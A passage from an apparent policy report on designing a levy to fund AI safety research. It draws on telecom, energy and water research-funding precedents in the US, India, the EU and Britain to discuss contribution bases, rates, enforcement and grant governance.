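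Inspecting a sample of the work is cheap, but it deters bad work only if failing an inspection costs the firm enough. Suppose an insulation firm saves £3,000 a home by cutting corners, and repairing a faulty home costs £18,000. If inspectors visit 3% of its homes and it has to repair only those that fail, repairs cost it an average of £540 a home, so cutting corners is still profitable. Inspecting 7% would raise that average to £1,260, which is still less than the firm saves.

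The regulator can change this by applying the failure rate to the whole claim, as Ofgem did with its 11% deduction for bulbs. If a developer claimed 2,000 evaluation runs and an inspector could not reproduce 20 of a random sample of 100, the developer would lose credit for about 400 runs. The margin of error is roughly eight percentage points either way, so a cautious regulator might deduct only 12%. The statute should state that credit is provisional and that officials may extrapolate from a sample. Under ECO, an installation counts unless Ofgem has enough evidence to reject it, and Ofgem had rejected only 6,868 by June 2025.

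Independent scoring is probably the most important safeguard. The regulator should choose the scorer and pay it from a charge on developers that is large enough to fund all the checks needed. ECO's coordinators often worked for the installers they were supposed to check, and in Illinois the developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Scorers also need access to all of a developer's claims, so that the developer can't give different totals to different inspectors.

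To judge a new safety technique, the scorer could compare the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers, who face strong pressure to report gains that come from a better model, would do this voluntarily. A regulator could make the comparison a condition of credit. It could also repeat the labelling check by Desai and colleagues as new models appear. Their whole study took about 1,050 hours on a high-end AI chip, which is cheap for a government agency.

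The penalty for falling short should be higher than the cost of doing the missing work properly, or the developer will pay the penalty instead. The developer should also remain responsible for the quality of any work it hires a contractor to do. British energy suppliers mostly were not responsible for their contractors' work.

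## Setting a levy: who pays, on what base and at what rate

A regulator that charges a levy must decide which companies owe it, what quantity to charge it on (the contribution base) and at what percentage. It doesn't have to judge each company's research, because the companies owe money instead of work. American telephone companies have paid such a levy since the late 1990s. Their rate for early 2027 will be 48.3% of the revenue the levy covers, up from 17.9% in mid-2016, although the fund pays out about as much as it did then.

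### How the FCC calculates the rate

Each quarter, the FCC works out how much money the Universal Service Fund needs and then calculates the percentage that will raise it, called the contribution factor. The table shows the calculation for July to September 2026 from the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026).

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Expected cost of the fund's four programmes | 2,086.29 |
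| Administration | +65.82 |
| Corrections for earlier quarters | −148.98 |
| **Amount needed** | **2,003.13** |
| Carriers' projected interstate and international revenue | 7,221.91 |
| Minus the levy itself | −2,003.13 |
| Minus 1% for contributions that carriers fail to pay | −52.19 |
| **Adjusted base** | **5,166.60** |

Dividing the amount needed by the adjusted base gives 38.77%, which the FCC rounds up to 38.8%.

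The FCC subtracts the levy from revenue to avoid charging a levy on the levy. Most carriers recover the cost from their customers, and the money they collect this way appears in the revenue they report. If the fund needs *N* dollars and carriers expect revenue of *R*, the factor is

*N* / (0.99 × (*R* − *N*)).

Each carrier gets a matching discount on its own payment, according to *Contribution Factors*, a guide from the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), the non-profit that runs the fund. The discount this quarter was about 27.8%. A carrier that reported $1 million of revenue would be charged $388,000 before the discount and pay about $280,000 after it. For a customer with $100 of interstate charges, the levy can add as much as $38.80, or 28% of the new total.

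Under the same formula, the rate would have been higher, at 42.3%, if the FCC had not told USAC to put $125 million of unused money toward the schools and libraries programme.

### Why the rate keeps rising

The Universal Service Fund contribution factor was below 6% in 2000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Expected to Hit Record 39.3 Percent* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026) attributes the factor's rise over the past decade mainly to a shrinking base, because annual payouts stayed fairly stable.

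Carriers' projections support this. USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2016) gives assessable revenue of $14.74 billion for the second quarter of 2016, and its 2026 edition gives $6.91 billion for the last quarter of 2026. Figures for the years between come from tlp.law's *Proposed Third Quarter 2017 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2017), tlp.law's *FCC Releases Public Notice on Proposed USF 2019 Third Quarter Contribution Factor* (2019) and the Benton Institute's *Proposed Third Quarter 2021 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2021). An asterisk marks a funding need calculated from the contribution factor and the revenue.

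| Quarter | Projected revenue | Amount needed | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2016 | $14.74bn | $2.22bn* | 17.9% |
| Q3 2017 | $13.11bn | $1.90bn | 17.1% |
| Q3 2019 | $11.48bn | $2.23bn | 24.4% |
| Q3 2021 | $9.67bn | $2.31bn* | 31.8% |
| Q3 2026 | $7.22bn | $2.00bn | 38.8% |
| Q4 2026 | $6.91bn | $2.03bn* | 42% |

Between the second quarter of 2016 and the third quarter of 2026, revenue fell by 51% and the amount needed fell by about 10%. The factor would have dropped to about 16% if revenue had stayed at its 2016 level, and would have risen to about 45% if revenue had fallen but the need had not. The factor therefore rose because the revenue base shrank, and the lower need offset part of the rise.

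Some sudden jumps in the contribution factor were due more to spending than to revenue. The factor rose from 18.8% to 24.4% in a single quarter of 2019, too much for a gradual decline in revenue to explain. In other quarters, the main cause was a smaller revenue base. The Benton Institute's *Proposed Fourth Quarter 2014 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2014) reports a small rise that came mainly from a $315 million fall in revenue, while the funding needed barely changed.

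The rate also climbs faster as it gets higher, because a larger levy leaves a smaller adjusted base. When the fund needs 15% of carriers' reported revenue, the factor is about 18%. When it needs 33%, the factor is about 50%. *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4* (Neenan, 2026) reported a record factor for the second quarter in a row, and in November USAC announced a proposed factor of 48.3% for the first quarter of 2027. From the previous quarter's figures, either a 10% rise in the fund's need or a 9% fall in revenue would be enough to raise the factor to 48.3%.

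(In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the factor for late 2025, in Clement's opinion in *Consumers’ Research versus Federal Communications Commission* (2026), and the FCC has appealed, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*. The ruling turned on the FCC's authority to create USAC, not on the formula.)

### Where the revenue went

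The carriers themselves did not shrink. The FCC's *Universal Service Monitoring Report* (2025) shows that the total revenue of the companies that report to it rose from $516 billion in 2015 to $578 billion in 2024. Over the same period their telecommunications revenue fell from $214 billion to $109 billion, while other revenue, such as internet access, rose from $301 billion to $469 billion. (These totals include calls within a state and sales between carriers, so they are much larger than the contribution base.)

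Mobile service shows how much a levy's base depends on how it is defined. Carriers' reported telecommunications revenue from mobile phones fell from $75 billion to $27 billion in those nine years. Americans still use mobile phones, but more for data and less for calls, and the fund collects only on revenue from calls.

A mobile plan usually has one price for voice and data, so the carrier has to divide it. Suppose a customer pays $60 a month and the carrier counts $20 of that as voice. The carrier must then estimate how much of the calling crosses state lines. In 2006 the FCC set a default of 37.1% for mobile carriers, but they can instead use a study of their own traffic. With the default, $7.42 of the bill is assessable, and at a rate of 38.8% the levy is $2.88. If the carrier can justify counting only $10 as voice, and its study finds that 20% of calling is interstate, the levy on the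 same plan falls to $0.78.

Exemptions remove more revenue. In the second quarter of 2016, 1,070 of the 4,020 carriers in USAC's data were too small to contribute. Another exemption lets companies that mostly carry international calls pay only on their interstate revenue if it is less than 12% of their combined interstate and international revenue.

At the current rate, this rule can greatly increase what a carrier owes when its interstate revenue rises only slightly. A carrier with $10 million of combined revenue, $1.19 million of it interstate, owes about $333,000. If its interstate revenue rises to $1.21 million, it owes about $2.8 million, more than twice what it earns from interstate service. The rule was meant to stop contributions from exceeding interstate revenue, but it does so reliably only when the rate is below 12%. The FCC acknowledges the problem and invites affected carriers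 to ask for a waiver.

The carriers also supply the projections. USAC checks them against annual reports and settles the difference at rates that discourage low estimates. A carrier that projected too little pays the shortfall at the average of the year's two highest factors, and one that projected too much gets a refund at the average of the two lowest. In 2026 those averages were 40.4% and 37.3%. For the last quarter of 2026, USAC had to estimate revenue for 199 companies that had not filed.

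### Customers pay most of it

American carriers openly recover the levy from their customers, a practice called pass-through. *Wicker, Luján, Young, Kelly Reintroduce Bill to Explore Collecting USF Contributions*, from the Office of Senator Roger Wicker, notes that carriers usually put the cost on monthly bills. The charge may not exceed the contribution factor, so carriers can't add a profit to it under the fund's name. In 2024 companies reported $8.9 billion of such surcharges, including charges for state funds but excluding any cost recovered through higher prices.

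The burden therefore falls on people who still buy a lot of telephone service. On a bill with $10 of interstate charges, the maximum surcharge was $1.79 in mid-2016 and will be $4.83 in early 2027. A household that calls through an internet messaging app can avoid it. The surcharge may speed up the decline of the base by making ordinary calls less attractive, though people would have moved to mobile data and apps anyway.

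One remedy is to levy the charge on something that companies can't relabel so easily. Utah's state fund charges for each connection, whether the customer uses it for calls or data. Parker, Salter and colleagues (2025), in *Docket No. 25-999-09, Utah Universal Service Fund*, counted about 5 million connections in October 2025, which brought in $4.8 million that month, or a little under $1 each. The weakness of a flat charge is that a customer with a $15 line pays as much as one with a $150 line.

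Congress could also widen the base. A 2025 bill would require contributions from broadband companies and large online companies, including search engines, streaming services and cloud providers. Under the version described in Broadband Breakfast's *Feenstra Introduces House Companion to Senate Bill* (2025), an online company would be exempt if its revenue was below $5 billion or it carried less than 3% of American broadband data. Another bill, from Wicker, would only have the FCC study the idea.

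Telephone companies support the change because online companies profit from networks they don't pay to maintain. The online companies reply that they already invest in network infrastructure and that their revenue may be too unstable to support the fund. A former FCC chair warned that charging either group could raise consumer prices. Broadband bills would probably rise, but many households would also pay less for telephone service because the rate on it would fall.

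Under the 3% test, a chatbot company could earn $50 billion a year and remain exempt, because text uses far less data than video. Traffic would be a poor guide to what an AI developer should pay for safety research, though it may be a sensible measure of how heavily a company uses the network.

### India's argument over non-telephone income

India has charged its telephone companies a share of revenue since 1999. The licence fee became 8% of "adjusted gross revenue" in 2013, with five percentage points reserved for universal service. The licences defined gross revenue to include interest, dividends and handset sales. The companies argued that the government could charge only for the business it had licensed, and for years they paid on that basis.

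A telecoms tribunal largely agreed with them in 2015. In October 2019 the Supreme Court of India overruled it and held that the companies had accepted the broad definition when they took the licences. The telecoms department had told the court how much they owed in licence fees:

| Part of the bill | Billion rupees |
|---|---|
| Unpaid fees | 232 |
| Interest on unpaid fees | 417 |
| Penalties | 109 |
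| Interest on penalties | 169 |
| **Total** | **926** |

The total was about $13 billion, three-quarters of it interest and penalties. Separate charges for radio spectrum, which used the same definition of revenue, increased the total. The companies had gambled on winning, but the government had also let the disagreement over the definition run for well over a decade while interest accumulated.

The department then applied the ruling to state-owned firms that held telecoms licences for a sideline, such as GAIL, a gas company. It demanded about 4 trillion rupees from these firms, based on their whole revenue. The court objected, and in June 2020 the department withdrew about 96% of the demand.

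In September 2020 the court gave the telephone companies ten years to pay. A year later the government removed non-telecoms revenue from the definition for future years only, and offered a four-year pause in payments. It also converted part of the debt of Vodafone Idea, a struggling operator, into shares, and by 2025 it held about 49% of the company. In November 2025, six years after the ruling that was supposed to settle Vodafone Idea's old bills, the court allowed the government to reassess them.

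An AI levy could easily produce the same argument. A developer might earn interest on billions of dollars from investors, rent out spare computers, or sell a phone with an AI assistant installed. The law should list which of these count toward the levy. It should also require companies to pay the undisputed part of the levy at once and put the disputed part in a separate account until a tribunal rules, by a fixed deadline. Neither side would then gain by delaying.

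### The European fee that depends on profit

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, pay for their own supervision. The European Commission estimates the annual cost of this supervision and divides it according to each service's number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit for the previous year. When this limit reduces one provider's fee, the Commission charges the difference to providers that are still below their limits.

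A company with no profit therefore pays nothing, however many users it has. The first fees, for 2023, totalled about €45 million and depended on 2022 profits. Amazon, Snap and Pinterest had reported losses for that year, so they owed nothing. Meta received a bill for about €11 million and complained that profitable companies were paying for the supervision of unprofitable ones that might need just as much attention.

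Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to adopt its method of counting users. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block, rather than in the individual decisions addressed to each company. The court left the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

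The judgment suggests that a legislature should settle the counting method openly before anyone invoices companies, though it did not decide whether unprofitable companies should pay. New York's "pro rata" charge does not even define the quantity to be counted.

### Five bases for an AI levy

AI developers differ from telephone companies in ways that make it harder to choose a base for the levy. Some have billions in revenue but lose money. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying. A few belong to conglomerates that earn most of their money from other businesses.

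| Base | Can officials measure it? | Easiest way to avoid it | Loss-making developer | Open-weight developer | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Fairly easily, if the law defines AI sales | Bundle AI with another product | Pays | Pays little | Must separate AI sales from the rest |
| Profit | Easily for a whole group, poorly for its AI work | Move costs into the AI business | Pays nothing | Often pays nothing | Can set internal prices to suit itself |
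| Training compute | Partly, from chip and cloud records | Train abroad or stay below a threshold | Pays | Pays in full | Pays for AI work only |
| Tokens | Partly, with access to the provider's systems | Under-report or change how text is divided | Pays | Pays only on its own service | May use its own models untaxed |
| Equal shares | Very easily | Stay below the entry threshold | Pays | Pays in full | Pays one share, whatever its size |

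Profit is the fairest base if the aim is to charge those who can best afford it. But the companies training the most powerful models, which create much of the need for safety research, may report losses for years because they spend so heavily on computers. Faivre and Cen discuss requiring conglomerates to report AI profits separately or put the AI business in its own subsidiary. Even then, the group decides what its AI subsidiary pays for computers and what its other businesses pay for the model, so it could make the AI profit disappear by changing those prices slightly.

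Training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model, is closer to the source of the risk. A levy on it would reach loss-making and open-weight developers, and both New York and the EU already use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. But it has serious problems as a base for payments. Developers could train abroad, and a threshold would encourage them to stop just below it. Faivre and Cen call such thresholds brittle. The levy would also miss the computing a model uses to answer questions, which would give developers a reason to shift computing there from training.

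Charging for all compute would solve that last problem, but payments for the same output would still fall as developers became more efficient. A 2026 paper on token taxes by Irwin, Wu and Barez, also titled *Position*, gives the example of a developer that learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations. Its payment would halve although the customer received the same product. That would be a success for a levy meant to discourage computing, but a research fund would have to keep raising its rate, as the FCC does.

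Tokens track use but are not a standard unit, because each developer's software divides text differently and the count also varies by language. If one model splits a document into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,300, a flat charge per token would cost the second developer 30% more for the same work. A developer could also report fewer tokens than it processed. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the counts, with a standard charge for each type of model as a fallback. But they accept that outsiders can't yet verify token counts reliably without access to the model's internal workings. Companies that run downloaded models on their own machines would escape altogether.

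The tax in that paper is a percentage of the price of the tokens, so it is effectively a levy on one kind of revenue. Charging revenue directly would be simpler, because officials could compare a developer's return with its audited accounts and its customers' payments, and wouldn't need to inspect the model.

A levy on revenue also has a loophole, the same one that emptied the American fund. A software company can add an AI assistant to a $30 office package and call the whole $30 a software sale. Faivre and Cen expect firms to relabel their AI activities, and suggest classifying companies by their own marketing. A company that advertises an "AI-powered" package would then find it hard to deny that it sells AI. This check is useful, but it doesn't determine how much of the $30 should count as AI revenue. A default share based on the assistant's price when sold alone would help. Any developer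 that wanted a lower share would have to prove that the lower figure was correct.

Open-weight developers are the hardest case for a revenue levy because their models may carry serious risks and earn almost nothing. Charging them heavily could discourage them from publishing their models, which would also hurt outside safety researchers, while exempting them would annoy competitors that pay. A modest minimum payment is a reasonable compromise. There is a precedent in the levy that funds the management of telephone numbers in American telecoms. Under the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces the Proposed North American Numbering Plan Administration Fund* (2026), companies pay 0.01134% of revenue or $25, whichever is more.

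### Dividing a $300 million levy

Suppose Congress wants $300 million a year for shared safety research and four developers must provide it. (Their figures are invented.)

- Developer A sells $50 billion of AI services and loses money.
- Developer B sells $29 billion and makes a profit of $2 billion.
- Developer C sells $20 billion and makes $1 billion from AI, but it belongs to a group the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, which reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025.
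- Developer D publishes open-weight models, sells $1 billion of services and loses money.

Their shares of training compute are 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%, and their shares of tokens are 40%, 20%, 35% and 5%. The table shows what each would pay, in millions of dollars.

| Base | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 150 | 87 | 60 | 3 |
| Whole group's revenue | 31 | 18 | 250 | 0.6 |
| AI profit | 0 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
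| Training compute | 135 | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| Tokens | 120 | 60 | 105 | 15 |
| Equal shares | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

With total AI revenue of $100 billion, the levy is 0.3%. If the whole group's revenue counts, the base grows to $480 billion and the rate falls to about 0.06%, but C's share of the levy rises from 20% to 83%. Most of its payment would then depend on search advertising and other businesses with little bearing on the safety of its models, just as GAIL's bill depended on its gas revenue. The group could cut the payment by selling its AI division, but saving $190 million a year is a weak reason to break up a company of that size.

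Basing the levy on AI revenue alone is fairer to C, provided the law also covers the AI that C uses internally. A company that uses its own model to answer questions in its search engine makes no separate sale of AI. The regulator could value that use at the price C charges a large outside customer. Without such a rule, C could provide more AI than any other company and still report modest AI sales.

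Equal shares would take 7.5% of D's revenue and 0.15% of A's. A charge on profit would leave B and C to pay the whole levy while the largest developer paid nothing. Meta complained of much the same thing in Europe.

### When some of the revenue escapes

If bundling, foreign sales or exemptions remove a third of the $100 billion base, $66.7 billion remains, and raising the same $300 million requires a rate of 0.45% instead of 0.3%. A developer with $50 billion of revenue and no way to avoid the levy would then pay $225 million instead of $150 million.

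Even a 0.45% levy would add only 9 cents to a $20 monthly subscription if the developer passed on the full cost, compared with 6 cents at 0.3%. A company has far less reason to restructure its products to avoid a charge of this size than to avoid one of 38.8%. The levy on the levy is also negligible at these rates, so an AI fund could leave out the American adjustment for it.

A shrinking base would become a problem if nobody had to respond to it. Congress could cap the rate at, for example, 0.6%. The base could then halve before the fund ran short, at which point Congress would have to revise the definition of the base or reduce the budget. The United States has instead let the telephone rate climb every few months for years while Congress discussed who else should pay.

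The law should also avoid sharp thresholds. If developers with more than $500 million in revenue paid the levy on all of it, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would owe $1.5 million at a rate of 0.3%. If the levy applied only to revenue above $500 million, the same company would owe $3,000. Exempting the first $500 million would slightly reduce the base, but no developer would gain much by staying just under the threshold.

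A charge based on last year's accounts is easy to check, but it lags behind fast growth. A developer whose sales grew from $10 billion to $30 billion would pay $30 million instead of the $90 million its current sales imply. USAC's method of charging on projections and settling up afterwards suits AI better. A young developer may honestly misjudge its sales by half, so the law could allow a margin of error before the less favourable rate applies.

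## Awarding the money: research funds in electricity, gas and water

Someone has to decide which researchers get the money a levy raises. American gas and electricity customers have paid for research through their bills since the 1970s, mostly without knowing it, and the funds they supported are the closest precedent for a levy that pays for AI safety research. Customers couldn't judge the research, and the companies with the ability to do so had interests of their own.

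### The Gas Research Institute

In the 1970s the United States was short of natural gas, and the gas industry had no coordinated research on finding more of it or using less. Federal regulators encouraged the companies to pool their efforts, and in 1976 the companies founded the Gas Research Institute, a non-profit that planned research and hired laboratories and universities to do it. From 1978 to 1992, interstate pipelines that were members of the institute added the same charge to every unit of gas they carried (Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding*, 1997). In 1992 the charge was 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet, which supported a budget of $200 million (Oil & Gas Journal, *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research*, 1992). A household that burned 100,000 cubic feet a year would have paid about $1.51.

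The National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development at the Gas Research Institute* explains that the institute's staff ranked proposals by expected benefit per dollar. They estimated what a new product would save the industry and its customers, reduced that figure to allow for technical and commercial failure, and divided the result by the project's cost. For example, if a better furnace would save $100 million, had a 30% chance of working and would reach half its market, the expected benefit would be $15 million. If the project cost $2 million, it would score 7.5.

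The calculation counted only the institute's own money as a cost. If a manufacturer put another $2 million into the furnace, the total cost would be $4 million and the true ratio 3.75, but the score would still be 7.5. Leaving out partners' money rewarded staff for finding partners, which made the budget go further, but it also overstated the public's return on the total spending.

Committees of gas company managers advised on the rankings, a board of senior executives from member companies approved the budget, and the federal energy regulator reviewed the programme every year. The managers had technical problems to solve, and staff found it easier to win their support for short-term projects. Winning support for safety and environmental research was harder, because its main benefit was helping companies avoid future costs. The institute protected this work by reserving 7–9% of the budget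 for it, although by 1997 it was planning to make safety projects compete with other projects on the same scores.

The scoring system also gave credit for increasing gas sales, which benefited the industry but did not obviously benefit the customers who were paying for the research. Large industrial customers sued. In 1989 a federal appeals court told the regulator to check whether successful research would benefit the existing customers who had paid for it.

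### How discounts emptied the gas fund

The uniform charge worked as long as customers had to pay the pipelines' regulated prices. In the late 1980s, competition allowed many customers to demand discounts. A pipeline still owed the institute a fixed sum, so when it waived the charge to keep a customer, its shareholders paid the uncollected amount. Membership in the institute was voluntary, and two pipelines resigned.

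To stop others from following them, regulators approved a new arrangement in 1993. Pipelines could waive the research charge before cutting their own prices, and had to pass on to the institute only what they collected. For example, if a pipeline's full price was 50 cents plus a research charge of 1.5 cents, and a customer negotiated a total of 51 cents, the institute received 1 cent. At 50 cents, the institute received nothing and the pipeline still collected its full price. The cost of research therefore fell increasingly on customers who had no other supplier. In the mid-1990s the institute cut its staff, and its budget by 20% to $175 million (Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government Facilitating research*).

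In 1997 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission proposed a permanent charge that every interstate pipeline would have to collect and could not waive, whether or not it belonged to the institute. The charge would have paid only for "core" research, in areas such as safety, the environment and basic science, where the benefits are widely spread. The institute classed about $90 million of its 1997 projects as core. Companies could have chosen whether to pay for the rest. William Hogan, a professor who sat on the institute's board, warned the regulator that voluntary funding would encourage free-riding.

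Opposition forced a compromise under which the compulsory funding would fall from $164 million in 1998 to $60 million a year by 2002 and end after 2004, as Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) reported. The institute merged with a gas laboratory in 2000, and the combined organisation asked for a new charge worth $48 million a year. Fertiliser makers, gas producers and industrial users objected. In its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected the request because the new organisation had inherited the promise to end the compulsory funding, and it did not rule on whether the research was worth the money.

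Voluntary funding replaced only a small part of what the charge had raised. *History of U.S. Natural Gas R&D* (Edelstein, 2017), a presentation by the successor organisation, reports that 30 states had approved research funding through gas bills, which brought the organisation about $15 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the 1992 budget, even before adjusting for inflation.

An AI levy would need both features that the regulator proposed in 1997. Each developer should owe the money whether or not it recovers the cost from customers, and no developer should be able to leave the scheme. The gas charge never had the second feature, and it lost the first in 1993.

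### Voluntary dues at the Electric Power Research Institute

In the early 1970s Congress considered a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity bills. The electricity industry avoided the tax by offering to run its own institute on members' dues, and Congress agreed, according to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development at the Electric Power Research Institute*. At the peak of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), its members owned about 90% of the country's generating capacity. In 1984 they paid $303 million (EPRI Journal, 1985).

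Most EPRI members were monopolies whose regulators let them recover the dues from customers, so paying cost their shareholders little. This changed in the 1990s, when governments began to open electricity to competition. *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), a report to Congress by its audit agency, GAO, shows that members' contributions fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, adjusted for inflation. Of 80 companies GAO contacted, 12 left EPRI in those two years, and most of the others stayed but paid less. Many companies moved their research money to private projects with a quick return, because a shared improvement might help a competitor more than it helped them.

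EPRI responded by letting members choose which projects to fund. Previously, each company had paid a fixed fee and received all the results. Now a project went ahead only if enough companies bought shares in it, and only those companies could see the results. A $1 million project with ten equal sponsors would cost each of them $100,000. If five withdrew, the others would have to pay $200,000 each or drop the project.

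An advantage of the new system was that companies were more likely to use the results of projects they had chosen and paid for. In the 1980s, EPRI had worried that in some areas only about 10% of its results came into wide use within three to five years. But EPRI's managers recognised that nobody would buy shares in long-term or risky work, so they set aside about 12% of the budget for it. All members still fund a programme of early-stage research, according to EPRI's *Technology Innovation*.

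AI developers compete much more directly than the old electricity monopolies did, so a voluntary institute for AI safety would probably look like EPRI in the 1990s from the start. Withholding its results from companies that don't pay would also be a poor way to discourage free-riding. If a developer declined to fund a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, it would release its next model without that method, and the public would bear much of the risk.

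### California's two research charges

A 1996 law opened California's electricity market to competition. The state expected competition to end most shared electricity research there, so the law also added a charge to the bills of privately owned utilities' customers. The charge raised at least $62.5 million a year for research, and a later charge on gas customers added $24 million. The California Energy Commission, a state agency, awarded the grants.

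In 2011 the state legislature had to decide whether to renew the electricity charge. Its independent adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2011), found that the agency had not shown substantial benefits from the more than $700 million it had spent. Some grants funded studies that had little to do with electricity, such as those on salmon habitat and the effect of climate change on where birds live. About 10% of the money had gone to research not directly related to the charge's purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report criticizes California electricity surcharge program* (2011). The law's list of eligible subjects included "climate change and the environment", and the agency had interpreted this broadly.

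The agency had claimed billions of dollars in savings. The analyst objected that this figure included all the savings from the state's building and appliance standards, some of which dated from the 1970s, two decades before the programme began. The California Energy Commission (2011) replied that the analyst had misread its estimate and that the criticism was "unfounded". The analyst did accept that the research had helped bring some products to market, such as heat-reflecting roofs, and recommended continuing state support with a narrower purpose, an expiry date and regular evaluations.

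Supporters could not get the supermajority they needed to renew the charge. Governor Jerry Brown then asked the state's utilities regulator to keep the programmes going under its own powers (*Southern California Edison Co. v. Public Utilities Commission*). The regulator created the Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC), which still exists. The Energy Commission and the three largest private utilities run separate parts of it. Between 2011 and 2025, the Energy Commission's EPIC spending included $334 million for 135 projects on buildings and $300 million for 68 projects that support new energy companies (California Energy Commission's *2025 EPIC Highlights*, 2026).

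The new programme has many of the old one's problems with evidence. Evergreen Economics' *Second Independent Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC) Evaluation* (2025) could not check its results against the official project database because the Energy Commission kept much of its information in a different one. Each progress update in the official database erased the one before. Nobody systematically recorded what happened after a project closed, when a new technology either spreads or disappears. The evaluators had to rely on interviews with the people who ran the programme. They did find some good practice, such as at the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, which said it wrote a final report on every project, including those it had stopped early.

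California has run research charges for almost 30 years despite this record, probably because customers can't easily avoid them and because the state's climate goals keep creating demand for the research. The gas institute lost its charge even though it could show far more finished products, so a fund's survival seems to depend more on who pays than on how well it performs.

### New York's refund

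New York charges its gas and electric companies for the work of the state's energy research authority. The legislature has to reauthorise the charge in the budget. The 2024 budget law (New York State Assembly's *NY A08808*) allowed the authority to use the charge to fund part of its research, along with policy work and a fuel programme. The charge also covered some climate-related expenses of the state's environment department. The governor's budget bill for 2026 (New York State Legislature's *S. 9008 A. 10008*) proposed the charge again.

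The 2024 law requires the authority to refund unused money to the companies in proportion to what they paid. If it collected $30 million and spent $24 million, a company that had paid 10% of the total would get $600,000 back. Refunds give companies some assurance that the fund won't build up a large balance, and legislators can see from them that the last charge was too high. But the refund rule can also encourage officials to rush out weak grants before the deadline. An AI fund could avoid this by counting money as used once the fund had promised it to a named project, and refunding only the rest.

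Renewing the charge so often gives legislators regular control, but it suits research badly. Completed utility projects in California took an average of three and a half years, and a laboratory can't hire people for that long with funding that may lapse in twelve months. The five-year authorisation suggested by California's analyst would be a better compromise.

### Competitions in Britain

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used competitions to choose projects. From 2010 to 2015, its Low Carbon Networks Fund offered local electricity network companies up to £500 million of customers' money for trials of new technology. The companies proposed trials, a panel of outside experts advised on the largest ones, and Ofgem made the decision. Winners had to share what they learned with the other networks.

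Unlike AI developers, local networks don't compete for customers, so they had little reason to keep a successful technique secret. AI developers would also be unlikely to propose a trial that might show their own product to be unsafe, so a fund open only to them would miss some of the most useful work.

Water customers in England and Wales pay for a similar competition, the Innovation Fund run by the regulator Ofwat. It had £200 million for 2020–2025, and Ofwat doubled this for the next five years. Water companies enter with partners such as universities and technology firms. This brings in outside ideas, but each one needs a water company to sponsor it.

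### Forecast savings and observed savings

Consultants who evaluated the Low Carbon Networks Fund in 2016 projected net benefits of several billion pounds. Most of that depended on companies across the country adopting the new techniques in later years. The water fund made its first awards in 2021, so estimates of its benefits are also mostly forecasts. The American funds have had longer to produce results, but their managers also claimed more benefits than anyone observed.

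| Fund | Claimed or projected | Observed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gas Research Institute | Benefits of at least 7 times the cost (1993); 4 to 9 times (2017) | 132 commercial products, processes or techniques by 1993 |
| Electric Power Research Institute | Good returns on projects that companies applied | In the 1980s, about 10% of results in some areas widely used within three to five years |
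| California's first charge | Billions of dollars in savings | Some new products and a contribution to efficiency standards; no agreed total |
| California's EPIC | Long-term changes in energy markets | $1.5 million in bill savings and 16,854 tonnes of avoided carbon dioxide from 18 projects |

The gas institute's figures come from Edelstein and from *How the Gas Research Institute (GRI) Helped Transform the US Natural Gas Industry* (1993). The Energy Commission produced the EPIC figures itself and, according to Evergreen Economics, did not give a detailed method. Those figures cover only 18 of its projects, so comparing them with the programme's total cost would be unfair.

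Shale gas shows how much the answer can depend on one project. Edelstein credits shale gas with saving American customers $50 billion a year. The gas institute and its successor spent $577 million on shale and other unconventional gas between 1978 and 2013, and helped pay for an early horizontal well in Texas in 1991. If their research deserves credit for 2% of one year's savings, it was worth $1 billion, more than it cost. But drilling companies and the federal government also paid for the work that led to the shale boom, and nobody can say how much of the credit the institute deserves.

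AI safety research has an even harder problem, because success often means that something bad did not happen. Southern California Edison told the EPIC evaluators that it had the same problem with wildfire prevention projects. Evergreen Economics suggested that the regulator and the companies agree in advance on what would probably happen without the project, then keep tracking the outcome after the project ends. An AI fund could do this for common failures, for example by recording how often models leak private data before and after developers adopt a new safeguard, and comparing them with models that don't use it. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such baseline, so the fund would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how many dangerous faults a method finds before release.

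### Who should choose AI safety projects

Any organization that gives out money can be captured, meaning the people who gain from its decisions come to control them. The table compares four ways to choose AI safety projects.

| Who chooses | Main advantage | Who might capture it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of AI developers | Knows the systems and can put results to use | The largest developers | Developers advise but don't vote on grants |
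| Independent grant panel | Can fund work that developers would rather avoid | Leading laboratories, whose staff and friends sit on it | Short terms, no votes on close colleagues' proposals, published reasons |
| Government institute | Can handle secret or dangerous information | Politicians, or its own staff who want the money for themselves | Separate budgets for grants and in-house work |
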